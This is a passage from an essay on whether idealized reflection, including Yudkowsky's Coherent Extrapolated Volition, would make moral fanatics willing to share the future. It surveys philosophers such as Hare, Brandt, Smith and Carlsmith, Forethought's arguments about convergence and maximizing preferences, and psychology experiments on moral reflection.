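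The philosopher Ingmar Persson proposed closing the gap with a veil of ignorance, where the teacher pretends not to know which of the three people he is and treats each possibility as equally likely. This gives the utilitarian answer, but a fanatic has no reason to pretend. Hare rejected the proposal because he wanted no pretence in the argument, and Rabinowicz agrees that nobody has to believe a conclusion that follows from premises they only pretend to accept.

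A weaker version of Hare's argument may survive. *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (Daskal, 2019) defends a restricted version that places real constraints on moral judgements but does not by itself lead to utilitarianism. Even Hare's full version applies only to people who make moral judgements, so a conqueror who wants the world but never says that he *ought* to have it does not contradict himself.

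### What people would want if they knew everything

Hare borrowed from the American philosopher Richard Brandt the idea that what matters is the preferences people would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. Brandt and several later philosophers built theories on this idea without taking Hare's further step from one person's preferences to everybody's. These theories are the most direct philosophical versions of idealized reflection.

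In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant available information, at the moments when it could make a difference, and nobody preaches, threatens or offers rewards. Brandt thought the desires likely to fade included those that rest on false beliefs, those absorbed from parents or culture, and aversions that began with one atypical experience. A man who hates a whole people because one of them once robbed him might lose his hatred. If the hatred survived, it would be rational in Brandt's sense.

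Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would advise his actual self to want, rather than what the informed version would want for himself. In a 1986 paper he imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, and on Railton's view this makes clear fluids good for him. Railton did not expect the ideal adviser to make anyone moral. He explained moral rightness separately, by what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, and a fanatic's adviser need not take that point of view.

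In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reason to do whatever their fully rational selves would want them to do. A fully rational self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. It has also made its desires as coherent and unified as it can, dropping those that fit badly with the rest and adding others that help make sense of them. Smith claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation, and that if they would not, there are no moral reasons.

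These theories do well against misinformed fanatics, at least in principle. Many Nazis believed in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a supposed record of a Jewish plot to rule the world. *The Times* of London exposed it as a forgery in 1921, but Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that a German newspaper's constant complaints about forgery were the best proof that it was genuine. A fully informed Hitler could not have said that, because the theories stipulate that he accepts the truth, though they don't explain how anyone could get him to accept it.

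Religious fanatics are harder to assess, since full information presumably includes whether God exists and what he has commanded. If the follower who abhors other people's worship is wrong about God, learning the truth would remove the main reason for his demands, but if he is right, it would make him more determined. Someone certain of his creed will expect to be proved right, so he need not feel threatened by the test.

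### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard invented the standard test case for theories like these in a 1999 essay. He imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has made no mistakes of fact or reasoning, and his desires fit together perfectly. Brandt's therapy would not change what he wants, and Railton's adviser would help him find more effective ways to cause suffering.

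Some followers of Immanuel Kant deny that such a person is possible. Christine Korsgaard, whose work Gibbard was discussing, argues that people who value anything must value their own capacity to choose, and that they can't consistently value it in themselves without valuing it in others. Gibbard's Caligula would reply that he values his own choices because they are his. This looks selfish, but it doesn't obviously break any rule of logic.

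In defence of convergence, Smith pointed out that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, for example about slavery. But the people who came to agree were ordinary human beings who already had a good deal in common, so their agreement is weak evidence about a Caligula. In papers from the 2010s, Smith tried to derive convergence from what it takes to be an agent. People who form their beliefs well must not let their wishes interfere with their thinking, so an ideal agent would want no interference with its own reasoning, now or later. Smith then argued that singling out oneself would be arbitrary, so an ideal agent would also want not to interfere with other people. If he is right, a perfectly rational agent would show something very close to the tolerant believer's restraint. The argument is weakest where it moves from one's own future self to other people, because Caligula needs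 his future self to think clearly in order to get what he wants but doesn't need his victims to think clearly.

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that all values depend on someone's valuing them, accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on her work, lists four things she says to make this easier to accept. Hardly any real person could be a coherent Caligula. If we imagined him in full detail, he would probably be so strange that his reasons would shock us less. His reasons are his alone, so the rest of us can still condemn him. We would also be entitled to stop him.

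Perfect coherence is rare, which gives some hope. Real fanatics usually have a jumble of beliefs, loyalties and resentments that can change under pressure. Philosophers also sometimes find a hidden conflict in a character who was meant to be coherent. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any agony that will happen on a future Tuesday. On one reading, his feelings change when Tuesday begins, and he spends the day regretting the painful operation he had calmly scheduled for it. Philosophy, et cetera's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) relays Street's remark that such a man is effectively at war with himself, since his earlier self would scheme to make sure that his Tuesday self suffers. A believer whose hatred of heresy stays constant does not have this conflict.

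A coherent Caligula could still reluctantly settle for a share if he learned that he would probably lose a war, even though nobody had refuted his values. His neighbours might refuse the deal because he would fill his share with victims.

### Whether anyone could have full information

The theories also assume that a fully informed version of a person is possible, and that there is only one. In a 1988 paper, David Velleman objected that people always take in facts in some form, whether as a sentence, a picture or a scene in front of them. The same fact can move someone differently in each form. A statistic about how many heretics died, a photograph of one of them and a diagram of the execution ground may all be accurate. Brandt tells people to represent the facts vividly, but he doesn't say which form to use or for how long.

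David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information about different lives would have to include what it is like to live them, and that no single mind could hold all of this at once. For example, growing up in a closed religious community involves never having known anything else, which someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience. If the person tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how they experience the later ones. If they forget each life before starting the next, they have to recover all the memories at the end and compare them fairly, and Sobel doubted that someone who had gone through this would be a reliable judge.

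Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people need certain traits to appreciate certain lives. A shy person and a bold one would experience a life of public conflict differently, so an adviser who could appreciate every possible life would need a personality very different from the original person's. The original person might reasonably ask why they should care what this adviser wants.

The order in which a fanatic learns the facts might affect what he concludes from them. Suppose the follower who abhors other people's worship spends ten years among the heretics, then studies the history of their persecutions of his own people. He might come to see them as friends whose ancestors did terrible things. If he studied the history first, he might see them as enemies with charming manners, despite ending up with the same facts. If order matters like this, "what he would want with full information" may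 have no single answer, and some of his idealized selves could reject his fanaticism while others confirmed it.

### Nothing neutral to choose between procedures

Joe Carlsmith had been inclined to believe that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he doubts that any procedure for producing the idealized version has a special claim to be the right one.

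Carlsmith borrows a contrast from the philosopher David Enoch between ideal judges of value and ideal judges of the time. We have good reason to prefer a watch with a fresh battery because the time is a fact independent of any watch, and a working watch tracks it better. On the theory he is examining, the idealized self's verdict *makes* something valuable for the person, so nobody can choose between two idealizing procedures by checking which is more accurate.

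Carlsmith doubts that full information is enough, although it looks like a neutral standard. A being that knew everything relevant might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines such a version of himself recommending a universe full of tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can't understand, and warning that filling it with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. This version of him may have seen something precious, or it may have turned into an alien, and no further fact seems to settle which.

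He also gives a more ordinary example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns altruists into egoists. People who have read it would disagree with people who haven't about whether reading it is a lesson or a kind of brainwashing. A fanatic's community might likewise call a sympathetic novel about heretics brainwashing.

People could perhaps choose the idealization procedure by their own present standards. Many already want to be better informed or less cruel, and CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal, relies partly on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But someone may have conflicting wishes about how to change, and Carlsmith asks why wishes about one's own desires should outrank the desires themselves. The usual example favors this approach, since it involves a woman who wishes she didn't want a colleague to suffer, and idealization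 removes her spite. But a fanatic may feel pity for heretics and regard it as a weakness. In 1943 Heinrich Himmler praised SS officers for having become hard in the course of mass killing. If idealization made such men more like the people they wished to be, it would remove their pity and leave their ideology intact.

The remaining option is to use whatever procedure the person would choose once idealized, which is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would look back on the brainwashing as the moment they learned what matters.

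Carlsmith allows that different procedures might agree often enough that the problem matters little. He is confident that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks, however much those versions disagreed about other things. Similarly, if nearly every reasonable way of informing the follower led him to accept his neighbours' prayers, he would have good reason to doubt his creed. But this agreement would still not be the kind of proof Hare wanted, because the follower could ask who decided which procedures were reasonable. Whether whole populations would agree that much is a separate and harder question.

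Carlsmith thinks people can treat their idealized selves as advisers but have to decide for themselves how far to follow the advice. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self and the process that had produced it. A fanatic who learned that his idealized self would happily live beside heretics could reject it in the same way.

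## Would reflection bring moral views together or make more people maximizers?

Coherent fanatics may be impossible to refute, but they are rare, so a settlement over the future would depend more on everyone else. If reflection led most people to similar values, they would have less to fight over and could more easily restrain the few who held out. But reflection could also move people's values further apart or make people want more, and then a share would satisfy fewer of them.

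### Why views might come together

Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may argue over euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences from legalizing it. Others come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to be good at correcting factual and logical errors. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, some moral questions may have stayed open only because nobody has been clever enough to answer them.

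Michael Smith argues that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, which supports the hope that reflection would bring moral views together. However, *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* points out that views can converge for reasons unrelated to moral truth, so the historical record needs separate study.

Reflection might also make people distrust some of their intuitions once they learn where these came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a thought experiment adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to a moral intuition, on the grounds that natural selection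 gave us the intuition because it helped our ancestors reproduce, and would have done so whether or not it was correct.

Philosophers have used such arguments against retribution, self-interest and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Retribution is especially relevant to dividing the future, because some people want the wicked to suffer forever. If they came to see this wish as an instinct that once deterred attackers, they might stop treating it as evidence of what anyone deserves. The argument could also apply to hostility to outsiders, which plausibly helped early human groups compete.

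Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some critics say the arguments would discredit far too many other beliefs. A religious exclusivist can also reject the premise, because he thinks his hatred of heresy comes from God's word rather than from natural selection. The broadest versions, by Joyce and Sharon Street, challenge all our moral beliefs, including a belief in tolerance.

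The narrower versions tend to favour one kind of morality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not universal benevolence. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that judgements based on rights and duties are less justified than judgements based on consequences. Someone who accepted all of this might stop wanting revenge and favouring their own people, but they might also respect their neighbours' rights less. They would end up close to utilitarianism. Reflection that was supposed to bring everyone together could therefore turn an exclusivist into a maximizer.

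### Why views might drift apart

*Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that most people's moral views probably wouldn't converge with reflection. People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. With advanced technology, people could have as much of them as they wanted and would turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who cares only about pleasure might design a life of unvarying bliss with hardly any wishes in it, and someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want would see little point in that.

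The essay compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres can't end up more than twenty metres apart. But if they walk a hundred miles in directions that differ by one degree, they finish almost two miles apart. Similarly, people may agree now only because humanity has done very little moral reflection. In the future, people could also alter their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities, which would give them many more ways to diverge.

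In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Moorhouse gives an example of a disagreement that may emerge later. Some people want the future to remain recognizably human, while others hope that very different beings, with different values, will eventually take over from us. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they can work together now, but Moorhouse thinks they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

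An objective moral truth, if there is one, might not solve the problem. Forethought expects that the truth would strike most people as weird or even alien, and that they might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about how moral beliefs are connected to motivation:

- According to internalists, anyone who sincerely believes that something is wrong is to some degree motivated to avoid it. People who suspect that the truth would be costly could then prefer not to learn it, just as some people avoid lectures about their duty to give to charity.
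- According to externalists, a person can accept a moral truth and feel no pull to act on it. Everyone might then agree about what is right and carry on as before, like people who believe they ought to give to charity and don't.

If there is no objective moral truth, people have even less reason to converge. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to decide what counts as pleasure, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast number of possible experiences is best. Other people would also have to decide how to weigh pleasure against knowledge, beauty or fairness. Forethought calls these choices "free parameters" and sees no reason why people with different intuitions would all set these parameters the same way. How people choose to idealize themselves adds more free parameters.

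This is a strong argument against expecting complete agreement, but peace requires much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as possible, and ask whether everyone would aim for that range. Two people who ended up with very different ideas of the good could still leave each other alone. They would only need to agree that each may run their own part of the universe, or at least that fighting over it would not be worth the losses.

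A share could also be worth a great deal to someone who regards it as a tiny fraction of what was possible. One participant in the discussion thread argued that if humanity will probably miss the best futures anyway, it should focus on improving its present course. Moorhouse wrote in the same thread that a future with a tiny fraction of the greatest achievable value could still be wildly better than today's world, and that its joys would be just as real.

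### How much small differences matter

Joe Carlsmith has pushed the argument against convergence much further. He starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile", meaning that if a superintelligence rearranged the universe to suit a goal slightly different from ours, we might find the result almost worthless. Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't also apply to other humans. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, are often similar people who think in similar ways. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it. Even two classical utilitarians could each see the other's universe as a waste if they disagreed about the best kind of pleasure.

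*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* describes Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* as pushing this logic towards a reductio ad absurdum. If the future goes well only under exactly the right values, a person can't trust anyone else with power, or even themselves next year, because a good book might have changed their values slightly by then. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he thinks many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But he says the hypothesis that human values would converge is suspiciously convenient and that nobody has properly defended it. He thinks much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with complete control. People already live beside others whose values they wouldn't want imposed on the universe, partly because no one has the power to impose them.

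Readers of the essay have suggested that human values might stay compatible partly because many people want others to flourish by their own standards. If I want that for you, my ideal future has room for yours, however strange your values become. This would make sharing easy, but an exclusivist wants heretics to flourish by *his* standards, and reflection would have to change that desire first.

Another reply uses the example of a world of completely selfish people who want plenty of tasty food and don't care if others starve. They would all still support building a machine that fed everyone. The example works because nobody can eat an unlimited amount. If their appetites grew with the supply, each would have a reason to want the machine for themselves.

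### Why people might want more

Wealth can turn someone with modest wants into a maximizer without changing their values. Suppose Nadia enjoys using galaxies for herself, but each one adds less than the last. If she already uses c galaxies, another adds about 1/c to her satisfaction. She also has a mild wish to see the universe full of happy lives, and each galaxy she devotes to this adds 0.1, however many she has already given.

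Nadia keeps her first ten galaxies, because until then keeping another one adds more than the 0.1 she would get from giving it to the cause, and she gives away every galaxy after that. With ten galaxies she seems entirely selfish, but with a hundred she gives away 90% of them, and with a thousand, 99%. If her wish to help the cause were ten times weaker, she would keep the first hundred, but with a thousand she would still give away 90%. Once someone is rich enough, a preference that is linear in resources determines what happens to nearly everything they own.

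Forethought thinks this is a good argument that most resources will go to whichever preferences are slowest to be satisfied. These preferences may not be kind. A person could want ever more blissful copies of themselves, ever more shrines to their own image, or galaxies as collector's items. The amount billionaires give away today doesn't suggest that wealth makes people generous. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year. They give away around $50 billion of that, or roughly 6%.

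Some people might want more galaxies than a rival, whatever the total. They would be harder to satisfy than Nadia, because every galaxy the rival gained would feel like a loss. In the model of the believers and the utilitarians, this preference has the same effect as hatred, even though nobody thinks the rival's way of life is evil.

Patient people may also end up owning more. Someone who values the distant future as much as the present has a reason to save. If their wealth grew by 3% a year and an equally rich neighbour's grew by 1%, after two centuries they would have about fifty times as much as the neighbour. People with long-term goals could therefore come to control most resources without persuading anyone, unless people had already divided the universe by then.

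Forethought says that reflecting with the help of superintelligence might plausibly make people much more likely to adopt goals that are linear in resources and give full weight to the distant future. For example, someone who thinks a happy life is good may struggle to explain why the billionth happy life matters less than the first, or why a life matters less if it begins in a thousand years. If they want their views to be consistent, they may drop these distinctions.

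But consistency doesn't require anyone to value happy lives in this way. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a coherent view on which a person just wants their own "neck of the woods" to be as they like it and the rest of the universe to be free of anything morally repugnant. MacAskill thinks he would probably end up with strong preferences about the whole cosmos if humans, aliens and AIs would largely come to agree after reflection, but he expects to stay closer to ordinary common sense if hardly anyone would agree.

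### What larger appetites do to compromise

A settlement is harder to reach when each side's desire for more doesn't fade as its share grows. In the model of the believers and the utilitarians, if each side's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share and neither hates the other, they have 20% of the universe to bargain over. If satisfaction rises only with the square root of the share, with the same odds and losses from war, the utilitarians would settle for about 39% and the believers for far less, leaving 54% to bargain over. The sides in the first case can still make a deal, but they have much less room to misjudge each other's strength.

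People also gain less from trade when they want more. Imagine a thousand people and a million galaxies. If 900 of the people want only one galaxy each, the other hundred can have nearly 10,000 each, perhaps by offering the majority small favours in return. If reflection gives everyone linear preferences, an equal division gives each person 1,000, about a tenth of what the maximizers get in the first case. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is also a tenfold difference, which implies that about one person in ten will have linear preferences of some kind when the bargaining takes place.

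Maximizers have even less to trade if each needs matter arranged in a different, very specific way, as two utilitarians with slightly different theories of pleasure might. Reflection that brought people's views closer without full agreement might therefore leave them with less to trade than before.

If reflection makes more people maximizers, the effect on peace depends on what they valued before. In the model, two groups that strongly hate each other can't agree on any division, so turning both into tolerant maximizers would make a settlement possible. But most people today have fairly limited wants and aren't exclusivists, so they can compromise while giving up little. They would lose that option if reflection turned them into maximizers too.

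### Acting on moral uncertainty

People who have reflected carefully may still be unsure which moral view is right, and this uncertainty could restrain them. Suppose a ruler can take every galaxy without a fight. She is 70% confident in a maximizing view, on which every galaxy she fills with happy lives is equally valuable. She is 30% confident in a view on which other people should have room to live as they choose. On the second view, it would be best to leave them half the galaxies, but the first tenth matters most.

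Under one rule for handling moral uncertainty, a person scores each option according to each moral view, multiplies each score by her confidence in that view, and chooses the option with the highest total. The result depends on how she compares scores across views.

| What the ruler does | Score on the maximizing view | Score on the view that others need room | Total if both scales count equally | Total if the maximizing scale counts 100 times as much |
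|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every galaxy | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Leaves others a tenth | 90 | 90 | 90 | 63.3 |
| Leaves others half | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35.3 |

If both scales count equally, she leaves a tenth to the others. But a utilitarian may say that a galaxy of happy lives matters far more than anyone's wish to be left alone. If she accepts that the stakes are a hundred times larger on the maximizing view, she takes everything. (The last column shows this case by dividing the second view's scores by 100.) Philosophers have no agreed way to compare stakes between moral views, and this rule favours whichever view assigns the highest stakes.

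The rule can even turn a modest person into a maximizer, the opposite of the restraint that people hope moral uncertainty will produce. If the maximizing view's stakes were a thousand times larger, the ruler would take everything even with only 1% confidence in that view.

Another rule is to imagine a moral parliament, which Dale and Saad favour for deciding what values AI should follow. The ruler gives the maximizing view 70 delegates and the other view 30, and has them negotiate. If they voted, the larger group would always win. In one version, the delegates instead bargain as if one of them, chosen at random, would decide whenever they failed to agree.

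The maximizing delegates would then face a 30% chance of losing half the galaxies. Without a deal, they can expect a score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, while the other delegates can expect 30. Leaving a tenth of the galaxies to other people gives both groups 90, so both prefer it to no deal. This holds however large the stakes are under the maximizing view, because each delegate judges the outcomes only by their own view.

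A parliament protects the neighbours only while the ruler has real doubts. If her confidence in the maximizing view rises above 80%, that view's delegates do better without a deal than by giving up a tenth. At 99%, they would give up at most half a percent, and if she is absolutely certain, no other view has any seats. Reflection may lead a dogmatist to doubt, but it may also resolve the doubts that made someone else cautious.

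### Experiments on prompted reflection

Psychologists have tested a much more modest kind of reflection, lasting minutes. Greene's theory of moral judgement predicts that quick, emotional thinking leads people to follow moral rules, while slower thinking leads them to weigh consequences. If he is right, reflection should make people more utilitarian, and perhaps push some towards maximizing views.

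Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested how reflection affects moral judgment in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012). They gave people puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants had to work out the price of the ball (five cents). Participants also judged three dilemmas, such as whether a submarine captain may shoot a dying crewman so that the rest have enough oxygen to survive. Doing the puzzles first should have put people in a more reflective mood for the dilemmas. Those who did so rated the killings as more acceptable, on a 1-to-7 scale, than those who did the puzzles afterward, but the difference was barely significant.

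In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) repeated the experiment with different puzzles and described earlier attempts by Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019). None of the three found a significant difference.

| Experiment | Participants | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
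| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | about 80 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

The average difference between the groups across the three replications, weighted by size, is almost exactly zero. Members of the original team found a much larger effect in 2014 with a different dilemma, but from only 17 people. Pereira also found at first that participants who solved more puzzles before seeing the dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers. That result was no longer significant after Pereira removed one person, who had finished the survey in 95 seconds and already knew the material.

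*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some encouraged people to think by giving them more time or telling them to consider the dilemma carefully. Others made thinking harder, for example by having people memorize a pattern of dots while they answered. On average, more reflection moved judgements in the utilitarian direction by 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny and not quite statistically significant. Small studies with the opposite result were suspiciously rare, which suggests that some went unpublished. One correction for this changed the estimate to −0.02 and another to −0.11.

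A small effect may still exist. Among studies that confirmed their method had changed how people were thinking, Rehren's estimate was 0.11 and statistically significant. But approving of one death to save several lives is very different from wanting every galaxy, and a few extra minutes of thought can't show what years of reflection would do.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of reflection matters. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules. If this also happens outside the laboratory, asking people to justify their choices could lead them to respect their neighbours' rights more instead of turning them into maximizers.

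Convergence also depends on whether reflection helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. In their second experiment, Paxton, Ungar and Greene described consensual incest between adult siblings and gave people either a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument had a bigger advantage when people had time to think. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), a different team repeated this experiment with 347 Czech students and then with another 717, giving some of them two minutes to reflect. The strong argument did slightly better than the weak one in the larger group, but extra time did not change its advantage in either group.

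*Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) nevertheless found that people who were more reflective by habit condemned disgusting but harmless acts less strongly and were less likely to treat them as moral matters. Differences in politics, age, gender and education did not fully explain this. An exclusivist who stopped seeing a neighbour's private worship as a moral matter would have much less reason to refuse a share. But the study compared people who already differed in how reflective they were, so it can't show that making an exclusivist more reflective would have the same effect.

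## Would a fanatic agree to be idealized?

Experimenters can ask volunteers to think for another two minutes, but they can do little if someone regards thinking about the question as a sin. In theory, CEV avoids this problem because an AI would work out what people would want after idealized reflection, so people wouldn't have to reflect themselves. A fanatic could still object to the procedure, and could refuse to run it if he controlled the AI. Even if he agreed, his idealized self might be as fanatical as he is.

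### How CEV extrapolates a person

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for box A. Someone who gave him box A would respect his decision without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

To find people's volitions, an AI would model each person's mind in detail and then change the model. Yudkowsky describes four changes, which he compares to giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, or letting them grow up for another fifty years, and then asking for their opinion.

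- "Knew more": the person learns the relevant facts, such as which box holds the diamond.
- "Thought faster": the person also thinks longer and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred decides to kill Steve and tells everyone that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he did outgrow it, the thought of killing Steve would horrify him, so the AI leaves the killing out of his volition.
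- "Had grown up farther together": people change through contact with each other, so the AI models them living and arguing together instead of each deciding alone.

Three quantities affect how much anyone should trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a volition is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard it explained. At medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

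Suppose the follower of the creed that abhors other people's worship would, after idealized reflection, want to leave his neighbours' temples alone. He would reject that conclusion today, so this volition lies at medium distance or beyond. Yudkowsky thinks that someone trying to help a friend should stop if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate each other badly and are too inclined to interfere. Yudkowsky would let an AI go further.

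### Combining everyone's wishes

CEV acts on wishes that many extrapolated people share. A wish carries more weight if more people hold it, if they feel it strongly, or if it belongs to a settled philosophy. Opposition reduces its weight, though muddled opposition reduces it less. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. This should worry people who live alongside fanatics, because fanatics have strong feelings and settled philosophies, and CEV would discount their views only if those views turned out to be muddled.

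Yudkowsky also proposed that blocking an outcome should take less agreement than imposing one. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Under this rule, the more possible futures a proposal rules out, the more support it would need. A ban on torture rules out a small part of what could happen, so it would need fairly little support. A ban on every faith but one would leave humanity only a narrow range of futures, so it would need overwhelming support, and the neighbours' temples would probably be safe. The believers might have more success with a small taboo, such as a ban on one blasphemous picture.

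However, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rule within days, and left both versions in the essay. He worried that if large changes needed near-unanimity, humanity could never get away from the programmers' first attempt. He decided to treat the rule as something people might choose for a pleasant future, not as a fixed part of the starting procedure. A large enough majority could therefore rewrite the procedure and drop the protection.

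Yudkowsky took the danger seriously. If only 20% of people turned out to be kind after extrapolation, the rest might agree that anyone can do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. This would be a share-based settlement with no limits on what owners do. The majority might also vote to exclude the kind 20% from later decisions. Yudkowsky refused to build in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off.

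He also considered giving each person an AI that served their own volition, which would be close to giving everyone a share from the start. He rejected this as a starting point because any mistakes in the rules for dividing things up would be permanent. He argued that humanity could move from a collective decision to separate shares, but not back. Under CEV, people would get shares only if extrapolated humanity chose that arrangement.

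### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda built a superintelligence. He answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, because its builders would make the same kinds of technical mistake as everyone else. He then imagined programmers skilled enough to avoid those mistakes. They still want to reduce Israel and the United States to ash and to subordinate women to men. But they know they are not wise, and they dread the thought of future Muslim scholars looking at their AI in horror. They reason like this:

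1. Suppose an atheistic American Jew were building the AI instead. What advice would stop him from ruining the future of Islam?
2. They could tell him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it commands, but he would never agree, and he might misread it.
3. He would listen only to advice that he would also want them to follow. So they need advice that could rescue anyone from a deep error, including errors they are making themselves without knowing it.
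4. They would advise him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more and thought better.
5. They would still fear that his mistakes had marked him too deeply, so they would ask him to include other people. He would not agree to include only Muslims, so they would ask for the whole world.
6. They then have to follow the same advice.

Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so the programmers would also want the AI to extrapolate a medium distance, far enough for everyone else to see the truth of Islam.

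The programmers don't have to doubt their faith much for this to work. Suppose one of them is 90% sure that his group understands God's will correctly, and 95% sure that humanity would understand it correctly after idealized reflection. If he only wants the AI to follow God's will, he should choose the reflection. If he is 100% sure of his group's understanding, he can only lose by choosing reflection, so he should program the AI with his creed. So the story works only for people who, like the Bayesian Nazi, lack a fanatic's absolute certainty.

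Secular programmers could agree to the same procedure while expecting the opposite result. In the earlier model of sharing and fighting, two sides that both expected to win a war could not make a deal. Here, both sides' confidence makes a deal easier, because each expects the procedure to favour its own view.

Fanatics who agreed to be idealized might change their minds if they saw the result. Yudkowsky writes that he would not want the terrorists to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists". He would prefer them to keep imagining Islam triumphant, so that they would not be tempted to interfere. If they appointed one of their own as Last Judge and he saw a world of atheists, he would probably switch the AI off.

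### Whether builders would be humble

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) retells the story as one in which the fundamentalists and the atheist accept each other's arguments and find that they share a single extrapolated volition. The paper recommends Yudkowsky's essay for making explicit assumptions that usually stay hidden in alignment research, but doubts that CEV is a useful way to think. Its retelling is more optimistic than the original, in which the fundamentalist programmers only imagine the atheist and settle on a procedure without knowing whether anyone will agree about morality. But the original does assume that they would apply to themselves a rule they had devised for an unbeliever. A fanatic could reply that the cases differ because he is right and the atheist is wrong.

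Yudkowsky expects humility because he thinks careless or dogmatic people would fail at the technical work. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme gives this some support, since it failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that the Nazis also built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, and that neither became more open-minded in the process. Fanatical regimes can let engineers think freely about engineering and nothing else. They can also get the technology without becoming humble, by stealing alignment methods that more cautious people have developed.

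Builders might also have no interest in anyone else's volition. Tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that an organization able to align a superintelligence could choose what to align it to, and without a commitment to the common good would choose whatever its own members thought was a good idea. In his story, Yudkowsky assumes away projects run by anyone like "Dennis", a character who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. He asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and says he doesn't know.

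### Idealization without deradicalization

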